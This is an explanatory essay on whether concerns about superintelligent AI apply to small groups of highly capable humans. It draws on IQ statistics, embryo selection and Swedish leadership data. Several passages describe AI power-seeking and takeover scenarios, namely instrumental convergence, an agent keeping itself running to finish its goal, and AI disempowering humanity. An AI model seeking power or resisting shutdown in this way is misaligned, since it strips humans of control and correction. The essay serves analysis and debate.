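# Should concerns about superintelligence extend to small groups of exceptionally capable humans?

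## The question and the three groups it concerns

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) fear that a superintelligent system could out-think everyone else, gain control of institutions and pursue aims that nobody could correct. The parity argument holds that whatever makes superintelligent AI dangerous would also make a sufficiently capable group of humans dangerous. This matters in practice because some of those who most fear AI want to make humans more intelligent instead. Their critics reply that such humans would pose the same danger.

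The worry predates the current proposals. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge considered amplifying human intelligence with computers and networks as an alternative to building AI. Vinge had hoped this path would be clearly safer but came to doubt it. Amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", Vinge wrote, because evolution has left humans inclined to see competition as deadly. Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign. Vinge repeated the argument in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, crediting his friend Mike Gannis with the point that human brains carry "millions of years of bloody baggage".

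Human intelligence amplification, in its current broad sense, is any method of making living or future people more intelligent than they would otherwise be. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI built by present methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might work out how to build superintelligent AI safely. These researchers would need years or decades, and the AI companies would have to shut down first. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned", meaning that the smartest people share the basic prosocial motives of everyone else. They still call it reasonable to worry about a power grab, but expect the risk to be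 manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

*How to Make Superbabies* (GeneSmith and kman, 2025) presents gene-edited children as a backup plan in case nobody learns to control AI. GeneSmith, who runs a gene-editing startup, thinks AI will probably have taken over before the first generation of these children grows up, and expects the plan to matter mainly if a disaster, a war or slow progress delays AI. *Biological superintelligence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims that enhanced brains solve the problems of aligning and controlling AI "by avoiding them entirely".

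Objections came quickly. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) replied that enhanced humans would pose the same alignment problem as AI, but in a worse form. A commenter under *How to Make Superbabies* wrote that the "second species argument", on its face, fits genetically enhanced people better than it fits AI. According to that argument, humans who create more intelligent beings may end up in the position gorillas now hold relative to us.

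### Superintelligence, alignment and the pursuit of power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, which *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes, covers "any intellect" that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive domain, so a biological mind could in principle qualify. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), a bill by the lawmakers Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, applies the term only to AI systems, so it would not cover a person with the same capacity. The bill also sets a lower bar. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

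No living human is a superintelligence, because superintelligence means exceeding the best human performance. The parity argument therefore has to be about degree. It borrows from the AI case the capability gap, which is the difference in problem-solving ability between an agent or group and everyone else.

Alignment is the match between an agent's aims and the interests or values of those it affects. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes the AI alignment problem as making sure that artificial agents want what people want them to want. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) separates this from the control problem, which is whether humans could contain or switch off a system more capable than themselves. An agent does little harm if it is aligned or if somebody can restrain it.

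Misalignment also comes in degrees, and slight misalignment is common. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. By that standard, every human is misaligned with every other. People worry about a much more serious misalignment, in which an agent sees far too little wrong with disempowering others, or wants something else so much that it gives their disempowerment little weight.

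Two ideas are why people expect misalignment on that scale from a very intelligent machine. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence is compatible with any final goal, so a very intelligent mind need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to keep existing, because otherwise it can't fetch the coffee. An agent that wants to cure a disease has a reason to acquire money, information and computing power. Most of these intermediate goals are forms of power, in the loose sense of things that help with many different projects.

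Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second lets the agent pick B or C. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences should treat each outcome as equally likely to be its favourite, so the probability that the agent prefers the second door is 2/3. If the second door offered *n* outcomes, the probability would be *n*/(*n* + 1). Having more options is a simple kind of power, and the agent would choose it under most possible preferences.

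In the same example, if one door leads to A or B and another to C or D, we can't predict which door the agent will take by counting options. More generally, Tarsney, who models agents as maximisers of expected utility with randomly drawn final goals, proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Very few people have ever had such a chance, however clever they were. If Tarsney is right, the theory is much less useful for predicting what a gifted physicist will do than what someone in command of an army of machines will do.

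Thorstad raises a different objection, using human examples. The claim that an agent will pursue power is stronger than the claim that power would help it reach its goals, and the claim that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is stronger still. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Most people seek some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world, a prospect most people find unappealing. Thorstad directs this objection at predictions about AI. Applied to people, it means that a parity argument cannot rest on the usefulness of power alone and also needs evidence about what very capable people want and what they would refuse to do.

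### Three groups

The debate often runs together three kinds of people who could hold an advantage over everyone else.

Exceptionally capable people alive today are far above average at solving problems that depend on thinking. The essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) describes this ability as solving problems where the bottleneck is thinking rather than strength, stamina or money. It includes mathematics and engineering, as well as political charisma, good judgement, creativity and empathy in so far as these help to solve problems, but not kindness, agreeableness, determination or conscientiousness. In practice researchers mostly use IQ, which is easy to measure but captures only part of this range. Living people are the only group for which there is direct evidence of how such ability relates to income, office and conduct.

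Enhanced humans are people whose intelligence has been raised by technology, such as embryo selection or gene editing. *HIA and X-risk part 2* defines strong enhancement as a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points. The standard deviation on IQ scales is 15 points, so this is a gain of two to a little over three standard deviations. Other writers imagine far larger gains. No one has yet produced such people, so everything said about their motives or politics is conjecture, grounded to varying degrees in what is known about existing humans.

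It is also unclear whether enhanced humans would be a small group, or a group at all. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that anyone could get access to enhancement, partly because restricting it seems unworkable and unjust. An online note, *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, adds that no single body would control enhanced people, who would grow up in different families, schools and nations. They would become a faction only if they shared some aim and could coordinate, or if someone had kept the technology for a chosen few.

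People who control advanced AI need no unusual ability of their own, because their advantage comes from the AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that large undertakings have so far required large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Leaders have had to persuade those workers that the project was at least acceptable. With an AI workforce, a few people could act on the same scale without having to persuade anyone.

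Solving the alignment problem could make this danger worse, since an AI that reliably does what its owners want gives them more power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as one side of a dilemma in which misaligned AI might disempower humanity, while AI controlled by some humans would give them unprecedented power, with which plausibly no human can be trusted. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, also distinguishes a group of humans using AI to seize power from AI systems seizing power for themselves.

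One popular thought experiment shows how easily the cases blend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, conveys the risks of AI by imagining a "country of geniuses" that appears around 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that it has some 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quoted a passage in which the country takes ten cognitive actions for every one by the rest of the world, and a national security adviser would have to rank it as the gravest threat. Anyone alarmed by this country has already conceded something to the parity argument, since its inhabitants are people. But the country has enormous numbers and superhuman speed as well as talent. A few dozen brilliant humans would have only the talent, and the thought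 experiment does not show how much of the alarm would remain.

### Ability, position and pluralism

Exceptional ability is easy to confuse with elite status and expertise, which it sometimes brings. An elite is a small group with disproportionate influence over institutions, and its members need not be exceptionally capable. The heir to a fortune can belong to an elite without any special talent, and a brilliant logician may have no influence outside academic seminars. 80,000 Hours puts the wealth of the three richest men in the world at around $1 trillion, which is good evidence of their influence but very little evidence of how well they reason. An expert, such as a tax lawyer or a virologist, knows one field thoroughly but can be quite ordinary outside it.

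These distinctions determine which evidence is relevant. A finding that rich people or officials behave badly is evidence about elites, but it is evidence about exceptionally capable people only if ability caused the behaviour or brought them to their position. A finding that clever people are cooperative on average offers little reassurance about those who seek power.

Power is concentrated when a few people can make important decisions without the consent or cooperation of the rest. The opposite, in this debate, is pluralism, an arrangement in which several independent groups with different values share power and can contest decisions. Pluralism differs from majority rule, in which the larger number decides. A majority that silences the courts, the press and every minority has ended pluralism, though it still rules as a majority. A country where courts, provinces, churches and unions can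 each obstruct a decision may be pluralist even when the majority does not get its way. The difference matters because a small, very capable group might take power by winning elections. That would satisfy majority rule even if nobody outside the group could contest its decisions any longer.

### The argument in premises

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people reason about AI risk, identifies several arguments that superintelligence is dangerous. The most common of those relevant here, made by 12 speakers, is that AI systems become vastly more capable, pursue goals at odds with human welfare, gather resources and displace humanity. Another, made by four speakers, is that a much more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, who then cannot control it or bargain with it. The second argument applies more readily to humans because it does not depend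 on a mind with alien goals.

Combining the two gives the parity argument its usual form. Superintelligence is dangerous because:

1. Its capability gap over everyone else is large.
2. The gap becomes control over institutions.
3. Its aims may disregard the interests of others.
4. Others cannot correct it afterwards.

To these the argument adds a premise about people:

5. A small group of humans could meet the same four conditions to some degree.

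Therefore concern about superintelligence should extend to such a group, to that degree.

The argument for concern requires all four conditions. A group with a large capability advantage is harmless if it never gains control, and a group that takes control with bad aims does limited damage if others can remove it at the next election. Someone can therefore resist the conclusion by disputing one premise, even if they accept the others. Conversely, a reader who is sure that brilliant people pose no special threat may conclude that intelligence is less dangerous than the AI literature suggests, unless some condition holds for machines but not for humans.

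Even a human group that met every condition would not produce quite the same outcome as AI. Bales distinguishes domination, in which some hold illegitimate power over others, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a whole loses its influence over the course of civilisation. A human dictator dominates other people, but a human still makes the decisions. On these definitions, only AI could disenfranchise humanity. The risk described by the parity argument is domination, along with whatever the rulers then choose to do to the people they rule.

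People answer this question in four ways. Some extend the concerns to exceptionally capable humans, arguing that a large, unchecked advantage is dangerous in any mind and that humans have a long record of abusing one. Others reject this because they think even the ablest people are too close to everyone else in ability, and depend too much on other people's cooperation, to escape correction. A third camp worries about enhanced people but not those alive today, because engineering might create a gap in ability that does not occur naturally. A fourth worries about who controls advanced AI, which could give a person of average intelligence an advantage that no genius has ever had.

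## How far the ablest humans can exceed everyone else

The parity argument first requires a large capability gap. An IQ score, the usual measure of human ability, is based on rank. Test makers give the same problems to a sample of people, rank the results, and convert each rank into a point on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of the population, not that they are 30% more intelligent than average.

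The share of people who reach a given level falls very quickly as the level rises. About 1 person in 31,600 is more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, and about 1 in 3.5 million is more than 5 above. The table applies the normal curve to the world's 8.2 billion people, treated as a single population, and to two groups of 10,000. One group is ordinary, and the other has the usual spread but an average 2 standard deviations higher, as a successful enhancement programme might produce.

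| Threshold | IQ | Frequency | Expected number in the world | Among 10,000 ordinary people | Among 10,000 enhanced people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 145 | 1 in 741 | 11 million | 13.5 | 1,587 |
| +4 | 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 260,000 | 0.3 | 228 |
| +5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,350 | 0.003 | 13.5 |
| +6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 0.00001 | 0.3 |

The top rank among 8.2 billion people corresponds to an IQ of about 195. Some writers on enhancement speak of IQs of 300, which would be 13.3 standard deviations above the mean. Only about 1 person in 10⁴⁰ would reach that level, so the score doesn't correspond to any rank among living people. The figure comes from adding up the estimated effects of many gene variants and expressing the total in IQ points. The total might correspond to a real increase in ability, but no IQ test could confirm it, and nobody knows what such a person could do.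 Even scores around 160 are unreliable, because test makers standardise a test on a few thousand people, and probably none of them are at that level.

The curve also implies that the most intelligent people have close rivals. The expected difference between the highest and second-highest IQ scores in the world is only 2 or 3 points. The few dozen most intelligent people alive can't be far ahead of everyone else, because thousands of others are almost as intelligent. If IQ rank is a good guide to what people can do, this is a serious problem for the premise as it applies to living people.

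### Einstein on the scale of minds

Differences in performance can be much larger than differences in rank suggest. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a review by a research group that studies the future of AI, collects several examples. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion, so a beginner should expect to score about one point in 100,000 games against the champion. In many activities, according to *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median practitioner is much closer to a complete beginner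 than to the best in the world.

Most of these examples involve a single skill that people spend years practising. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the difference comes from general ability rather than learning. A chess champion has no particular advantage in a courtroom or a cabinet meeting. The examples show that a few people can be far ahead in one field, which is not enough to support the parity argument.

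Yudkowsky thinks the human range is small. In a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, he contrasted two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale has the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. On the scale he thinks is relevant to AI, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He puts the two humans at almost the same point because their brains have the same parts. He thinks a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart, and our descendants might not see much difference either. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

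In *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the disagreement with two intelligence scales, though he warns that IQ doesn't really work this way. The first scale puts a chimpanzee at 30, the "village idiot" at 60, an average human at 100 and Einstein at 200. The second puts them at 60, 90, 98 and 100. Alexander defends the second scale by arguing that evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and about five million more to get to humans, while the step from an average human to Einstein needed only random variation in existing brains.

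AI took decades to cross most of the human range in the games that AI Impacts examined, which is evidence against the range being that narrow. Chess programs took roughly forty years to go from a rating of 1300 to 2800. A draughts program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but no program beat a player near the top of the world rankings until 1994. Go programs needed about 25 years to cover most of the human range. Alexander discussed these findings in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), and Yudkowsky has since conceded that AI took longer than expected to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. However, board games may be unusual, and the speed of AI progress is an indirect measure of how much people differ.

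Yudkowsky's diagram is about the design of brains, while AI Impacts is mostly concerned with performance, and similar designs can perform very differently. Runners' bodies are nearly identical, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. The parity argument depends on performance, because that is what would help one person outwit another. Yudkowsky's diagram is more relevant to how far intelligence can exceed that of the best humans, a question AI Impacts does not address. If it can exceed theirs by as much as Yudkowsky thinks, a superintelligent AI could be much further from Einstein than Einstein is from the rest of us, and the concern about AI would apply to living geniuses only in a very weak form.

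AI Impacts also explains why variation among people is weak evidence of how easy it would be to improve on the best of them. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, some of which probably reduce intelligence. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but adding one wouldn't necessarily improve it. If much of the variation in human intelligence comes from such mutations, repairing them could produce many more people like Einstein without producing anyone far more intelligent than him.

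### What embryo selection can add

Parents can already buy one method of enhancement. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic creates several embryos outside the body. A company can then read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of gene variants. If the parents implant the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over a random choice is

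*gain = i × r × s*

The selection intensity, *i*, is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo is expected to exceed the average of the batch. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The accuracy of the predictor, *r*, is its correlation with the trait, preferably estimated by comparing siblings. The spread among siblings, *s*, is 15/√2, or about 10.6 points, rather than the usual 15, because siblings have only half the genetic variance of the whole population.

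The geneticist Sasha Gusev made a sceptical estimate in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, assuming that a predictor based on common gene variants could explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ within families. The predictor's accuracy is the square root of that share, about 0.37, so selecting from ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 0.37 × 10.6, or about 6 IQ points. This is less than the typical difference of about 8 points between two IQ tests that one person takes within 30 days. Ten healthy embryos is also an optimistic number. The predictors available when Gusev wrote explained only 4.9% of the variation, enough for a gain of 3 to 4 points.

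Predictors have improved since then. Alexander reported in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* that a company called Herasight began selling an IQ predictor in 2025. The company claims a gain of 6 points from selecting among five embryos and up to 9 from selecting among more. Alexander, who declares a conflict of interest, finds the claim plausible partly because the company had worked with Alex Young, a geneticist whom all sides cite on how such scores can mislead. By 2026, a newly published predictor correlated at about 0.36 with siblings' scores on a reasoning test with only 13 questions. After a correction for the unreliability of such a short test, the estimated correlation with underlying ability is about 0.45.

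An accuracy of 0.45 gives a gain of about 7 points with ten embryos and means that the predictor explains about 20% of the variation. That is above Gusev's ceiling, while the uncorrected figure of 13% is just below it. The correction is reasonable, because parents who select an embryo are trying to change the child's ability rather than luck on a particular test. But the developers have kept the scoring algorithm secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't fully check the result. The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that common variants explain over a third of the variation in test scores, which would raise the limit to about 9 points for the best of ten embryos.

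More embryos would not help much. At an accuracy of 0.45, the best of 1,000 embryos would gain about 15 points on average. A gain of 30 points, enough to count as strong enhancement, would require choosing from about three billion.

Even the modest gains are predictions that nobody has yet been able to compare with the abilities of adults, because the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected with a polygenic score only in 2021. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* points out that a correlation found in today's adults may not hold for embryos, because the environment may change before they grow up. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, which tested breast cancer scores, advises against using such screening on its own to choose embryos routinely. Embryo selection also requires IVF, which accounts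 for only 2 or 3% of American births. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected selection by itself to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years, and the newer predictors give little reason to disagree.

Larger gains would need other techniques, such as iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would select the best embryos, use their cells to make new eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Several generations of selection would take a fraction of the time one human takes to grow up. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, this could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations. When Millidge reviewed the field in 2025, scientists had made eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not in humans. Gene editing could avoid some of the repeated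 selection, but reliably changing many genes in one embryo remains difficult.

Estimates of several standard deviations also assume that the effects of gene variants keep adding up. They mostly do within the ordinary human range, but they might not beyond it. For example, many variants might increase the same property of brain cells, one that most people have slightly too little of. Each variant would then help by itself, but a person with all of them could have far too much of that property. Nobody living has a genome anywhere near that extreme, so researchers cannot use existing data to check whether the effects would still add up.

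### Limits that apply to people and not to machines

Human brains have physical limits. Alexander suggests in *Superintelligence FAQ* that human brains may have stopped growing because larger heads would not fit through the birth canal. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* adds that the human gene pool contains a limited number of variants that increase intelligence. Once people had used them all, they would have to write new and better ways of learning into the genome, which would be extremely hard. Experiments would also be expensive, and could be immoral or illegal.

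Enhanced people would also need time to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area*, a post in favour of amplifying human intelligence, notes that an enhanced person born today would not be doing research for 20 to 25 years. Each new version of the technology would require a similar wait before anyone knew how well it had worked in adults.

AI systems avoid most of these limits. A brilliant person can teach students and recruit colleagues but can't copy themselves, whereas a developer can copy a trained system onto any suitable computer, so one exceptional system can become thousands. The copies can pass on what they have learned, and they don't need to sleep. People can also edit an AI system directly, and a sufficiently capable system could help to redesign itself.

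Yudkowsky and Soares estimate in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that machines could also think 10,000 times as fast as humans. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one firing, it would still be 10,000 times as fast. This argument is about what physics allows, and actual systems have been much slower. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calculates that a typical large language model, on the hardware of its time, could produce about 50 words or word fragments in sequence per second, not far from human reading speed. But the same hardware could process many requests at once, so even a system with no advantage in speed could do the work of many people.

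Even a much smaller speed advantage would matter. A machine with exactly Einstein's ability, running 200 times as fast, would do five years of Einstein's work in nine days. No known method of enhancement offers people anything similar. Speed is the clearest difference between the two cases, because an AI system could pull far ahead before anyone had time to respond, while an enhanced generation of humans would take decades to do so.

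Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an advantage has to be large to be decisive. They give the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other peoples without larger or differently built brains. This helps the parity argument, since it suggests that humans could do great harm with a much smaller advantage than an AI system might have. But the conquistadors' advantages came from their society's technology and methods of planning, so their success is weak evidence of what a gap in individual ability would do.

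### A new population or a continuum

Millidge expects enhancement to produce a large gap eventually. In this forecast, laboratories would make vast numbers of embryos, edit them, repeatedly select the best, and grow those in artificial wombs. Millidge puts the cost at roughly $100,000 per person, about the price of IVF and surrogacy today. A trillion dollars, comparable to spending on AI data centres, would pay for ten million enhanced people a year, more than twice the number of babies born in the United States. The enhanced people could spend part of their earnings on producing more.

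Such people need not be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. If ten million were born in a single year and averaged 4 standard deviations above the mean, five million of them would be above that level, compared with about 260,000 people in the whole world now. Millidge argues that millions of geniuses would change technology and the economy almost as much as AI could. But millions of people are not a small group, and the danger would be that one population came to depend on another, rather than that a few brilliant people seized control.

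The forecast depends on several technologies that do not exist yet. Millidge allows 15 to 30 years to develop them, at least 20 more for the first children to grow up, and further time for their work to have an effect, for a total of 40 to 50 years or more. The cost estimate is also very rough, as Millidge acknowledges. It leaves out the cost of raising and educating ten million children a year, which could easily exceed the cost of producing them.

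A commenter under *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* expects a much more gradual change. Parents would adopt the technology slowly and for different purposes: some only to reduce the risk of disease, others to add a few IQ points, and a few to add as many as they could. By the time a stronger version was available, earlier versions would have spread more widely. The commenter also estimates that currently usable genetic effects account for only about 20% of the variation in IQ, so parents could raise a child's expected score but could not choose the result. Enhanced people would therefore fall along a continuum instead of forming a separate class. *New cause area* likewise predicts that enhanced children would vary so much that no clear line would divide them from others.

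This reply works better for small gains than for large ones. If enhancement raised the average by 1 standard deviation and left the spread unchanged, a randomly chosen enhanced person would score below a randomly chosen unenhanced person about 24% of the time. That would fall to about 8% with a gain of 2 standard deviations, and to about once in 5,000 comparisons with a gain of 5. Embryo selection alone adds about half a standard deviation, so the two groups would still overlap heavily. With iterated selection or extensive editing they might not, especially if access differed between countries. Another commenter under *New cause area* imagines Bulgaria adopting enhancement while Romania bans it. There could then be a continuum within Bulgaria but a large gap between the two countries.

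## Whether greater ability brings greater power

The second premise of the parity argument is that a gap in ability leads to control over institutions. Testing it requires a measure of ability that doesn't include success. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas of life, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. That would make the premise true by definition. A test that people take at 18, before they have any power, avoids this problem, and Sweden has the results of such a test for almost a whole generation of men.

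### Swedish leaders at 18

Between 1970 and 1996, the Swedish military tested nearly every man in the country when he was about 18. The written test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and each man was scored from 1 to 9. Psychologists also interviewed the conscripts and gave them a second score for qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

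Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the results for 1.3 million men with company records from 2004 to 2010 and found about 26,000 who had been chief executives in that period. The median chief executive of a large company (one with at least $1.3 billion in assets) had scored higher than 83% of men on the written test, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five were in the top 5%. They stood out more in the interview, where the median was above 92% of men, and they were also tall. In a combined score weighted to predict who became a chief executive, the interview counted for 58%, the written test for 31% and height for 12%. An extra centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

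A man's chances of running a large company rose with his score, all the way up the scale. Men with the top score of 9 made up 4% of the population but 17% of large-company chief executives. Men with scores of 6 or below made up 75% of the population and 31% of the chief executives. A man with the top score was therefore about ten times as likely to run a large company as a man in the lower group. This estimate is rough because the study's figures imply only about 145 such chief executives, about 25 of them with the top score. Even among men with the top score, only about 1 in 2,000 ran a large company in the seven years studied.

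Ability explained little of what the leaders earned or did once they were in charge. The median large-company chief executive earned more than 99.9% of the population, but the test, the interview and height together accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay. Adams and colleagues also tested whether executives who had moved between companies ran each one in a consistent way. The three traits explained very little of the differences in how they managed.

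Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests to study candidates for the Swedish parliament and municipal councils. Mayors had scored 0.68 standard deviations (about 10 IQ points) above the average man on the written test, and members of parliament 0.84 (about 13 points). Average scores rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament.

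Family connections can't account for most of this. Elected politicians' lead over their own brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the population. The politicians' fathers had incomes spread almost evenly across the national distribution, so politics was not mainly a career for the children of the rich.

The table shows average scores for men in several occupations in 2011. Politicians' scores were slightly lower that year than over the whole period.

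| Occupation | Written test (1–9) | Approximate IQ | Interview (1–9) | Average earnings (thousand kronor a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 118 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 115 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 113 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 113 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 110 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 109 | 6.4 | 679 |
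| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 106 | 5.8 | 379 |

Doctors scored highest on the written test, well ahead of the people who govern the country or run its large companies. Leaders did better than academics in the interview. But the two scores aren't fully independent, because the psychologists saw each man's test result before interviewing him.

Both studies cover men in Sweden, a stable, wealthy democracy. Adams and colleagues doubt that chief executives in other countries would look very different, but Dal Bó and colleagues warn against extending their results to the rest of the world. Winning a Swedish election probably takes different abilities from carrying out a coup.

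### American leaders and selective universities

In the United States, researchers often have to infer leaders' ability from where they studied. Jonathan Wai and colleagues (2024) examined 30 groups of influential or highly accomplished Americans, including presidents, senators, Nobel laureates and the chief executives of the 500 largest companies. According to Education Next's *The Surprising Role of Public Universities in Forging America’s Leaders*, they found that a very small number of prestigious universities had educated a large share of these people.

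These universities look for high test scores, so the finding suggests that ability helps people reach the top. But they also strongly favour applicants from the wealthiest families, and the degree itself helps graduates' careers. A team led by the economist Raj Chetty reported in 2023 that graduates of 12 leading private universities were three times as likely to work at a prestigious firm as otherwise similar students. Education Next objects that this result is partly circular, because the team counted a firm as prestigious if it employed many graduates of those universities.

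People who control access to a position also tend to choose people like themselves. Supreme Court justices who studied at one of the 12 universities hire more clerks who did the same. Wai and colleagues examined 30 groups, including Harvard's faculty, nearly half of whom had studied at Harvard.

The result also depends on who counts as influential. Wai and colleagues included members of Congress and federal judges but left out governors and state supreme court justices. Education Next found that the 49 governors with degrees had graduated from 46 different colleges. State leaders in general were more likely to have attended a leading public university than one of the 12 private ones.

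Leaders look less exceptional when judged by test scores than by their degrees. Wai estimated in 2013 that 38.6% of the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies had attended a university selective enough to suggest that they were in the top 1% of ability. Adams and colleagues point out that only 17% of large-company chief executives in Sweden were in the top 4% by test score. Swedish companies are smaller on average, so the American estimate may still be right, but the difference is a reason to distrust degrees as a measure of ability.

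### Whether more ability would help leaders

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, use the Swedish figures to argue that even a superhuman AI system would have little advantage as a leader. Leaders' average scores on tests of how quickly they process information are less than one standard deviation above the mean. Barak and Edelman argue that if this skill were the key to leading companies and countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population on such tests.

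Their explanation is that leaders have to plan a long way ahead. Engineers can test the design of a bridge before anyone builds it, but nobody can be confident in a ten-year strategy until much of the ten years has passed. The further ahead people try to predict, the more the result depends on small things they couldn't have known. Eventually the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, as with the weather. Ability should therefore help more in engineering, law or medicine than in choosing the direction of a company or country. Barak and Edelman also think it unlikely that companies would do better with more intelligent chief executives, because companies already pay so much for the people they choose.

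The Swedish scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Leaders would be only moderately above average even if extra ability never stopped helping, as long as luck and other qualities mattered too. Suppose that companies choose chief executives by an overall suitability score that follows a bell curve. About 1 in 9,000 of the Swedish men ran a large company, so the men they chose would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean in suitability, on average. On the written test they were only about 1 standard deviation above it. If suitability rises steadily with test scores, the correlation between the two is

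*r* ≈ 1 / 3.9 ≈ 0.25

In this simple model, every extra IQ point helps as much as the one before. A man with an IQ of 145 would be about 17 times as likely as an average man to run a large company, but his chance would still be only about 1 in 800. The leaders' modest scores are therefore good evidence that ability is one factor among many, but they don't show that the benefit of higher ability levels off.

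The Swedish test can't show this for the ablest people either, because it gives the same score to everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Men with IQs of 130 and 170 would both get a 9. This is range restriction, in which a trait seems to matter less because the data leave out much of its variation. The same problem affects comparisons among people who are already chief executives. Those with low scores probably had something else in their favour, which makes ability look less useful than it was in getting the job.

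A long-running American study has followed people who did exceptionally well on a university entrance test in mathematics when they were children. *IQ discourse is increasingly unhinged*, an essay sceptical of the conclusions people draw from such research, quotes a popular summary of the results that there is "no plateau of ability", even within the top 1%. But the study measured educational, occupational and creative success rather than control over institutions. Mark Zuckerberg and the mathematician Terence Tao were both participants, but only Zuckerberg controls one of the world's largest companies.

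The most capable people may also prefer other work. The high scores of Swedish doctors and economists fit this explanation. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the most intelligent people may not find the pay worth the pressure and uncertainty of running a company. But their data suggest that preferences are only part of the explanation. About 18,000 men in management had better combined scores than the median large-company chief executive. That is more than 100 times the number who ran large companies, and 3,610 of the 18,000 were already running smaller ones. Some of them may not have wanted a bigger job, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them felt that way.

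To the extent that preferences do matter, they have mixed implications for the parity argument. Able people who don't want power pose little threat, and their existence supports Thorstad's point that people often don't pursue power even when it would be useful to them. But the average scores would then understate what an exceptionally able person could achieve by trying, and a small group needs only a few members who want to try.

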